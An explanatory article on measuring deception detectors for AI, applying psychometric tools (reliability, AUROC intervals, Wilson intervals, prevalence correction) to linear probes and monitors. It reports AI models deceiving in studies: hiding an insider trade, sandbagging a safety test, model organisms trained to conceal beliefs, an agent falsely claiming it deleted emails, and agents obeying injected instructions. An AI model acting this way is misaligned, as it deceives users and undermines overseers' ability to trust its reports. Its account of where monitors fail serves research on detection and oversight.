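# Measurement error in interpretability claims about AI deception and intent

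## Probes, traits and measurement error

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from activations. Researchers have used probes since at least 2016 to find out what information a network carries, and they now apply them to properties that matter for safety, such as whether a model is lying or whether it registers that it is being tested.

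Probes are appealing partly because a capable model could deceive people while writing text that looks honest, in which case only its internals would reveal the deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome. This excludes mistakes and knowingly false statements made without intent to mislead. Some published results seem to show that detection is well advanced. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to detect deceptive answers to factual questions. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 70–80% for models above 7 billion, and passed 90% for versions trained to reason.

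Those percentages measure something nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence for over a century, and they developed psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, to deal with it. Psychometricians call the unobserved property a trait or a construct. Most of what follows applies their oldest tools to probes.

### Building a linear probe

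Researchers usually build a deception probe from pairs of prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) follows a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". Together, the two framings make up the contrast prompt. Under both, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They then record the activations at one layer on all but the last five response tokens. The remaining text, "The blue whale is the", could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe can't succeed just by checking the finished fact.

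*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its pairs from 306 true facts and keeps the instruction's own tokens away from the probe, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the label. The instruction still affects activations at the response tokens, since these draw on all earlier tokens. Nothing else differs within a pair, so any difference the probe detects must come from the instruction. Strictly, the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the response, and interpreting that difference as an intention to deceive requires a further inference.

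The next step is to find a direction that separates the two sets of activations. The simplest method subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Suppose each activation had only two numbers (real ones have thousands, such as the 8,192 in a model that *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines). If the honest activations average (1, 2) and the deceptive ones (3, 1), the direction is (2, −1). A new activation is scored by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5, so 2.5 is a natural threshold. If a new response has three tokens with activations (2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2), the tokens score 3, 1 and 4. Their mean is about 2.7, just above the threshold, so the probe flags the response.

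Logistic regression is the common alternative. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests both methods, writes it as P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w the direction, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that best predict the labels. Natarajan and colleagues use this version on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B and average over the response tokens.

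The term "lie probe" can therefore refer to several quite different instruments. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares published designs that take activations from the last token of a factual statement, the end-of-turn marker, most of the response, or the yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about the response. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, are built the same way but with different prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the standard version as the difference in mean activation between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that read like ordinary use.

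### AUROC, recall and false positives

To evaluate a probe, researchers run it on responses that already have a reference label from a human, a rule or another model. For example, four deceptive responses might score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four deceptive responses, a recall of 75%, and one of the five honest ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 25%.

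AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The deceptive response at 0.9 scores higher than all five honest ones, those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. That makes 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones. One probe in *The Geometry of Lies* has an AUROC of 0.109 in one setting and 0.936 in another.

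A probe with a high AUROC can still fail to separate lies from honest responses at a fixed threshold. Another probe in *The Geometry of Lies* reaches AUROCs of 0.882, 0.912 and 0.894. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest responses it passes) is 0.500 in all three cases, which is chance level. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new dataset shifts upwards by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold may flag every response.

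### True scores and error

All of these numbers would change somewhat if someone repeated the study, and classical test theory is the traditional way to estimate by how much. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* dates the theory to the early twentieth century and credits Charles Spearman with showing, in 1904, how to correct a correlation for measurement error.

The theory splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

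X = T + E

The textbook chapter *Reliability* uses the example of a rock that someone weighs several times, with slightly different readings. If the rock hasn't changed, the scatter comes from the weighing. T is the average reading over endlessly many repeats, and E is whatever remains on a given occasion. The theory also assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores and to each other. The variances (average squared distances from the mean) then simply add, so that var(X) = var(T) + var(E), and reliability is the share that belongs to true scores:

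reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Researchers don't observe T, so they usually estimate reliability by measuring twice and correlating the results. If the errors are independent, any correlation between the two sets of scores must come from T.

Reliability also gives the typical size of an error in the units of the score. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, computes reliability as (SD² − error²)/SD², where SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Solving for the error gives the standard error of measurement, SD·√(1 − reliability). If scores have an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the variance is 100, of which 84 is true variance and 16 is error, so the standard error of measurement is √16 = 4 points. If errors are roughly normal, a score of 60 is compatible with true scores from about 52 to 68. The standard error of the difference between two such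 scores is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7, so a five-point difference is very weak evidence that the true scores differ.

Reliability also depends on the sample. If the instrument has the same 4-point error but is applied to a more uniform group whose scores have an SD of 5, the total variance is 25 and error accounts for 16 of it. Reliability falls from 0.84 to 0.36, even though the instrument hasn't changed. The standard error of measurement varies much less between samples, which is a good reason to report it.

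Error also shrinks relationships. Spearman's attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.48, or about 0.35. The teaching guide *The Reliability Problem* explains why the bias is always in one direction. A correlation is shared variation divided by total spread. Independent errors increase the spread without adding to the shared variation, so on average they can only lower the ratio. Collecting more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

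Measurement error also shrinks differences between groups. In the guide's example, an instrument with a reliability of 0.5 reduces a true gap of 0.8 standard deviations to 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 for the true gap and 0.66 for the measured one. So a mediocre AUROC may come partly from noise in the scores.

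Noise in the labels has a similar effect. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that a program predicting every essay's true score exactly would still disagree with the recorded marks, because the marks contain error. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares language models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour, uses the square root of a noisy target's reliability as the ceiling on any correlation with that target. It drops comparisons in which the target's reliability is below 0.5, where even perfect prediction would correlate with the target at less than about 0.71.

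*True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) argues that correcting a correlation for attenuation does not give the correlation between two constructs. At best, the correction recovers the correlation between true scores, and a true score, despite its name, is not necessarily the real value of a trait.

### Reliable scores for the wrong trait

A true score is defined as an average over repeated measurements, without reference to the trait being measured, so the two can differ. Suppose a probe gives yes-or-no verdicts and, across many equivalent versions of the test, flags a certain deceptive response 80% of the time. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the response has a true score of 0.8, even though it is deceptive and should score 1.

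Whether the average is meaningful also depends on what counts as a repeat. Running one probe twice on one transcript will normally give the same score, so the reliability of 1 is uninformative. Useful repeats vary conditions that a researcher could just as well have chosen differently, such as the statements, the layer or the wording of the contrast prompt. Psychometricians call these conditions facets. Such repeats can disagree badly, depending on which facet changes. When Noël built evaluation-awareness directions from separate halves of the test items, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions built from different framings had an average similarity of only 0.3749.

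Random error, which varies between repeats, averages out as measurements accumulate. Systematic error recurs in every measurement and is included in T. The *Reliability* chapter gives the example of a mathematics test in English for pupils who speak another language. Part of each score reflects reading skill, and adding more questions in English won't remove it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same concern about probes. Test questions tend to have a typical benchmark layout and ordinary user requests don't, so a probe trained to separate the two may be responding to layout. Such a probe could be very reliable, scoring the same way on every new batch of items, while detecting only multiple-choice formatting.

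Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named trait. The classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Some tests have an agreed criterion. For example, an employer can check whether an aptitude test predicts job performance, and may not care what else the test measures. Construct validation becomes necessary when no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured.

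Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, this correlation needs no further defence. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other interpretations, such as that it measures academic aspiration. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The aspiration interpretation predicts a different pattern, so these results together make the anxiety interpretation more plausible, although no single correlation settles the question.

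A deception probe with one AUROC is in the same position as the palm-sweat test with its one correlation. The probe's labels may be no more trustworthy than the probe itself. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that judgement more than the test it was supposed to validate. Smith and colleagues find a similar weakness in deception research, where calling a response strategically deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. For instance, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be reacting to the name.

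An imperfect criterion needn't make validation hopeless. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the human sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than that sense and fit a theory of heat, so the original criterion became less important. Cronbach and Meehl call this bootstrapping. It worked because different kinds of evidence kept accumulating, and deception probes are at a much earlier stage.

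### Choosing the test-taker

The test-taker in a probe study could be a transcript, a model or a trained probe, and reliability means something different for each. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that most benchmarks tacitly assume classical test theory with the model as test-taker. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead measures the individual case being rated, and treats the model and the prompt as conditions of measurement. Even when the model is the test-taker, some researchers treat one model under many prompts as a population of respondents and others treat it as a single individual, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

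The reliability of probe scores can depend heavily on whether they are used to rank transcripts or models. Suppose, as a made-up example, that scores across several models have a variance of 100, with 4 from real differences between models, 80 from real differences between transcripts of the same model, and 16 from error. The reliability for ranking transcripts is 84/100 = 0.84. For ranking models on one transcript each, it is only 4/100 = 0.04, because variation between transcripts of the same model now counts as noise. Averaging 100 transcripts per model raises it to 4/(4 + 96/100), or about 0.81. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states it as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), for a test k times as long with a starting reliability of ρ. Averaging reduces only noise that differs from transcript to transcript, so it would not remove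 the effect of a quirk in the contrast prompt that raises one model's score on all 100.

Whether the effect of prompt wording counts as measurement error depends on what is being compared. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different contrast prompts, training facts, token choices and layers to see what made some perform better than others. They were comparing probes, so the effect of prompt wording was what they wanted to find. When a study compares models, the same effect is error.

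Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability coefficient is easily mistaken for a measure of the judge's accuracy. A language model judged 180 short answers against ten-point checklists, and a standard reliability coefficient computed from its verdicts was 0.5223. Error-free verdicts on the same answers would have given almost the same coefficient, 0.5231. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient mostly described the answers, which were the test-takers in this setup. Probe scores can be misread in the same way, because a reliability coefficient computed over transcripts depends heavily on which transcripts are included.

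### Four claims a probe result can support

What counts as the test-taker depends on the claim. When a probe is used to classify a single response as deceptive, the test-taker is the transcript. The relevant figures are then recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, plus the standard error of measurement for responses near that threshold. If that error is 4 points, a response that scores 3 points above the threshold could easily score below it on an equally reasonable version of the probe.

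A second claim is that this model deceives at a certain rate. Individual mistakes matter less for this claim if their frequency is known. If 2% of responses are deceptive, and the probe has 75% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it will flag 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.4% of responses, more than three times the true rate. The true rate can be recovered as (6.4 − 5)/(75 − 5) = 2%, but only if both error rates hold for the responses being tested, and researchers often measure those error rates on a quite different dataset.

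The claim that a model represents deception is about what its activations contain, so it doesn't depend on a decision threshold. A probe that is useless as an alarm could still be good evidence for it. But a high AUROC supports the claim only if the probe isn't detecting something that merely accompanies deception in the test set, and a low AUROC may only mean that the probe was poor.

When researchers claim that model A represents deception more than model B, the models are the equivalent of test-takers, and there are usually few of them. Each model also has its own activations, so researchers fit a new direction for each one, and a gap in scores can come from the fitting as well as from the models. Boxo and colleagues report a rise from chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 70–80% above 7 billion, which is probably too large to be sampling noise. The rise could mean that larger models represent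 deception more clearly, or that the small models often lacked the knowledge needed to answer correctly, which left little room for deception.

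## A strategic-deception probe and the uncertainty in its score, threshold and alarms

In February 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a probe that many later researchers have used as a starting point or a baseline. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* aimed to find out whether simple methods are good enough, so the probe uses logistic regression on the pairs of honest and deceptive framings that Natarajan and colleagues later adapted.

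Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They put the model in situations where it tends to deceive someone, such as playing a character with a reason to lie, hiding an insider trade, or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The team then chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests from the Alpaca chat dataset. They reported that the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses at that threshold.

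Apollo acknowledged several weaknesses. GPT-4o, given the transcript and asked whether Llama had been deceptive, did about as well as the best probes, even though the team had spent more effort improving the probes. The probe scored some honest confessions of earlier deception as deceptive. It also fired far less on Alpaca responses, which have nothing to do with deception, and Apollo concluded that it may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself.

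### An interval for the AUROC

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.96, the lowest of Apollo's figures, on 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses. That makes 10,000 pairs, of which the probe ranks 9,600 correctly. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.96 × 0.04/10,000), or about 0.002. But each response is in 100 pairs, so one honest response with a very high score can cause 100 ranking errors. The real standard error is about seven times larger.

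Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that allows for this. They had radiologists' ratings of scans in mind, but it works for any score that ranks two groups:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of deceptive responses and n₀ the number of honest ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random deceptive responses both outscore one random honest response. Q₂ is the chance that one random deceptive response outscores two random honest ones. Anyone with the individual scores can calculate Q₁ and Q₂ directly. A reader with only the published AUROC can use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which tend to make the standard error slightly too large when the AUROC is above 0.8.

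For A = 0.96, Q₁ is 0.9231, Q₂ is 0.9404 and A² is 0.9216. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.038, 0.146 and 1.862, which sum to 2.047. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0143, and 0.96 ± 1.96 × 0.0143 gives a 95% interval of about 0.93 to 0.99. Nearly all of the error comes from the Q₂ term, which shrinks only as the number of deceptive responses grows. Under these approximations, ten times as many honest responses would reduce the standard error only from 0.0143 to 0.0138. Deceptive responses are usually scarcer than honest ones, so their number tends to determine the study's precision.

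When the AUROC is close to 1, a symmetric interval can extend above 1, the maximum possible value. With the same 200 responses and an AUROC of 0.999, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0022 and an upper limit of 1.003. Hanley and McNeil suggest treating the AUROC as a proportion of m independent pairs, where m is the number that would give the same standard error. If m(1 − A), the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs, is below about 5, an asymmetric binomial interval is safer. For an AUROC of 0.96, m is about 188 and the expected number is 7.5, so the symmetric interval is acceptable. For 0.999, the expected number is 0.2, and an asymmetric interval runs from about 0.98 to just under 1.

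Comparing two probes can take hundreds of responses. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each method, assuming the two methods are tested on different cases. Running both probes on the same responses is more efficient, because a response that is hard for one will often be hard for the other, and the comparison can account for that shared difficulty.

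### Why related transcripts need resampling by scenario

All of this assumes that the responses are independent draws, but in deception studies they rarely are, because researchers write a few scenarios and sample many responses from each. Anything about the insider-trading story that raises the probe's score will raise it for every response to that story. From a hundred responses to one story, researchers can learn a lot about how the probe scores that story but rather little about how it scores deception elsewhere.

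Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much grouping related items can change the standard error on ordinary benchmarks. The 2,500 items in MGSM are 250 maths questions in ten languages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.86 percentage points when Miller treated all items as independent, and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping tripled the standard error.

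By a rough calculation, the same problem could more than double the standard error of a probe's score. Suppose the 100 deceptive responses come from ten scenarios with ten responses each, and scores from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean score is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent responses, so the 100 responses carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. If the honest responses cluster in the same way in ten other scenarios, the standard error rises from 0.014 to roughly 0.034, and the lower end of the interval drops from 0.93 to about 0.89.

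When every scenario contains both honest and deceptive responses, a shift that affects both equally adds less uncertainty to the AUROC, so this rough calculation is too pessimistic. Resampling by scenario works in both situations. The researcher draws ten scenarios at random from the ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps all the responses in each drawn scenario, computes the AUROC, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. Resampling single responses would break up the scenarios and give an interval that is too narrow.

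Resampling can also understate uncertainty when there are few scenarios. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and checked how often various intervals contained the true value. Intervals from the normal approximation and from resampling were too narrow, as were those from Miller's correction for grouped questions in small samples. They recommend Bayesian models, which can estimate the variation between groups explicitly. With only four or five scenarios, though, no method can reliably estimate how the probe would perform on a sixth that is unlike the others. Reporting the AUROC for each scenario is then more informative than pooling them and putting an interval around the result.

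### A threshold computed from tokens

A mismatch between Apollo's paper and its released code was a bigger problem for the headline recall than sampling error. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe from its description. They could reproduce the published recall only by using the code's threshold rule instead of the paper's.

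According to the paper, the probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, and the threshold is the value that only 1% of Alpaca responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled from all the Alpaca responses, but still compared it with response averages. When Cooney and colleagues switched to the paper's rule, recall on Apollo's role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

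The correction lowered recall, which only a higher threshold can do, so the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary chat responses. This is surprising because averages vary less than the token scores that go into them. One would therefore expect the 99th percentile of token scores to be higher than the 99th percentile of averages, and the pooled threshold to be too strict.

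Cooney and colleagues do not explain why, but differences in length could produce this result. For example, suppose 97 of 100 chat responses have 200 tokens each, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other three have ten tokens each, with every token scoring 3 in the first, 4 in the second and 5 in the third. These three responses contribute only 30 of the 19,430 tokens in the pool, or 0.15%, so the 99th percentile of the pool is still just under 1. All three have averages above that, which makes the false-positive rate 3%. A rule that counts responses would need a threshold above 4 to flag only one of them, and it would then miss a deceptive response with an average of 2, which the token-based threshold would flag.

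The drop of 23 percentage points is far larger than the width of most intervals discussed so far. No interval around the AUROC would have shown it, because the AUROC doesn't involve a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that recall at a fixed false-positive rate was unstable and could change a lot with the choice of layer.

Even a correctly computed threshold is reliable only for honest responses like those used to set it. The 1% rate on Alpaca describes responses to requests for things like recipes and summaries. If the probe partly detects text about deception, as Apollo suspected, honest responses in conversations about fraud or secrecy will set it off more often. Someone monitoring an agent at a bank would need the false-positive rate on honest banking transcripts.

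### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the probe works across many models and whether it works on lies that come from training. For the first test, they built a set of about 5,000 responses to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, so that a wrong answer under a lying prompt was unlikely to be a mistake. They used 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and fitted a new probe for each.

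Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 across models, with a range from 0.64 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.95 for several others. All four detectors in the study tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, so Apollo's result on Llama was not peculiar to that model.

For the second question, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately altered for testing, to hide something. One of them assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Many earlier model organisms may only have learned to make a false statement by reflex, with no contrary belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed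 the hidden belief, and checked that some of the organisms still acted on it in new tasks. This filter excludes lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

On these organisms, the median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe was 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but the threshold from Alpaca no longer fell between the two groups of scores. A new probe by Cooney and colleagues, which takes activations at the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", also had an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.65.

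*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for lies of this kind, against 0.75 for the follow-up probe. Its probe covers six layers and every token of the final exchange, and was trained on 163,016 transcripts, most of them from other models. A better probe can evidently recover much of the ranking accuracy, but it will still need a threshold that suits the transcripts it will monitor.

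### Recall from 37 deceptive runs

The gap between ranking and detection is especially wide in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of AI agents. It gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for example with a notice that threatened their future use. One agent ran out of its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted gone. A judge model compared each report with a record of the agent's actions and labelled explicit false claims as falsification. These labels contain errors, which the intervals below don't account for.

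The activations of Google's Gemini models aren't public, so Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of Gemini's runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. The probe results therefore describe what GLM computes while processing a false report by Gemini.

The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.017, so a symmetric interval would extend above 1. An asymmetric interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.995. With the threshold set at a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (56.8%), and at 1% it caught 7 (18.9%).

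For proportions from so few cases, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval for an observed proportion p in n cases is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The probe caught all 37 deceptive runs at a 5% false-positive rate, a recall of 100%. The usual 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when p is 0 or 1, so it would show no uncertainty in that recall. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

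| False-positive rate set on honest turns | Deceptive runs caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 9–34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 41–71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91–100% |

These intervals treat the runs as independent, but the benchmark's 477 task variants come from 257 original tasks, 173 of which supply two or more variants. A proper analysis would resample by original task, which would probably widen the intervals somewhat.

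Recall climbs from 19% to 100% as the false-positive rate rises by four percentage points. A small error in the threshold can therefore make the same probe appear to miss most deceptive responses or catch nearly all of them, and thresholds in this region depend on very few responses. Suppose a researcher has 300 honest responses and sets the threshold at the fourth-highest score, so that three, or 1%, score above it. The true false-positive rate at that threshold could easily be between 0.4% and 2.9%. If recall rises as steeply as it does for this probe, that range covers recalls from below 19% to above 57%.

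### False alarms per turn and per run

The AgentDecept figures measure recall per run but the false-positive rate per turn, and an average run has 16 turns. An honest agent therefore has about 16 chances per run to set off a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for n independent opportunities that each have a false-alarm rate of p. For p = 2% and n = 16, that is 28%. Without independence, it can be anything from 2%, if the false alarms all fall in the same runs, to 32%, if no run has more than one.

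The AUROC limits how high the false-alarm rate per run can be, provided it uses the same run scores as the recall figures. At the 2% threshold, 43.2% of deceptive runs fall below the threshold, and any honest run above it scores higher than all of them. An AUROC of 0.979 means that 2.1% of honest–deceptive pairs are in the wrong order, so at most 0.021/0.432, or 4.9%, of honest runs can be above the threshold. The rate per run is therefore probably nearer 2–5% than 28%, which would mean false alarms are concentrated in a small number of runs.

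Gao found a worse case in a test of prompt injection, where an agent encounters hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output and may obey them. An activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would obey. At the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The Wilson interval for the detection rate has an upper limit of 9%, so chance in a small sample can't explain the result. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7–20.0% on the test data.

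A small sample without false alarms also can't establish that a probe's false-alarm rate is very low. If a probe's true rate were 1%, it would still flag none of 300 honest responses with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 honest responses without a false alarm rule out rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but provide little evidence about lower rates. In general, zero events in n cases bounds the rate at about 3/n. On a service with a million honest conversations a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. To bound the rate at one in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 independent honest responses without a false alarm.

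Gao uses the same reasoning to derive a minimum sample size. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, a researcher needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) independent honest cases. At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 honest cases, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% rate. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

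### From alarms to a rate of deception

A probe that is too unreliable to judge single responses can still show how often a model deceives, as in the earlier example where a probe flagged 6.4% of responses and the true rate was 2%. The general formula behind that correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. With θ for the share of responses that are deceptive, and specificity for 1 minus the false-positive rate, it is

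θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a probe with a recall of 0.568 flags 3% of a model's responses. If its false-positive rate is 2%, the estimated share of deceptive responses is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.568 − 0.02), or about 1.8%. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the estimate doubles to about 3.6%. If it is 3%, false alarms account for every flag and the estimate is zero. At 4%, the formula gives −1.9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the estimator on reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. That is sensible for a final figure, but a negative result also means the assumed false-positive rate is probably too high.

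Uncertainty in the recall matters much less here than uncertainty in the false-positive rate. With the false-positive rate fixed at 2%, varying the recall across its whole interval, from 41% to 71%, only moves the estimate from 2.6% to 1.4%. But if the 2% comes from six false alarms in 300 honest responses, its Wilson interval is 0.9% to 4.3%, and that range alone allows estimates from 3.7% down to zero. A team that can check only a limited number of transcripts by hand would do better to check mostly honest ones, at least while deception is rare.

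The study of AI reviewers also combines the sources of error in one interval. It resampled whole papers, drew new values for recall and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the formula to the result, repeating this process 10,000 times. For a deception probe, the resampling would use whole scenarios or tasks instead of papers.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable when its denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is small. At AgentDecept's stricter threshold, with a recall of 0.189 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the denominator is 0.179. Each percentage point of error in the flagged share then moves the estimate by 5.6 points, compared with 1.8 points at the 2% threshold. A stricter threshold can therefore give a worse estimate of the rate.

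Cooney and colleagues' results show that the correction can be badly wrong when the error rates come from a different dataset. The correction's denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, which for Apollo's probe is 0.70 on prompted lies but only 0.04 on the trained organisms. Anyone who measured the error rates on prompted lies and applied them to a model with trained lies would divide by a number about 17 times too large and report far too little deception, even if the false-positive rate happened to be right.

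Both error rates and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that monitors agents handling transactions, measured recall per type of failure but the flagged share per turn, so it gives its corrected figures only as orders of magnitude. AgentDecept's recall per run and false-positive rate per turn would create the same mismatch. If the false-positive rate per run is between 2% and 4.9%, as the AUROC suggests, a flagged share of 3% is compatible with deception in 1.8% of runs or in none. In one batch in *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing. No correction can help there, because a judge that misses most failures may flag nothing whether failures are rare or common.

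When deception is very rare, the method breaks down even with low error rates. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, notes that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, almost any imperfection in specificity produces more false positives than true cases. The paper applies the correction only to reports picked out by a first search, where true cases are far more common. Someone looking for deception by an agent could similarly start with runs in which a tool call failed, since those give the agent something to hide, but the estimate would then cover only those runs.

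### The chance that one alarm is right

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know whether this particular response is deceptive. Recall doesn't answer that, because it starts from responses already known to be deceptive. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the formula in connection with fake images:

chance that an alarm is right = θ × recall / [θ × recall + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate]

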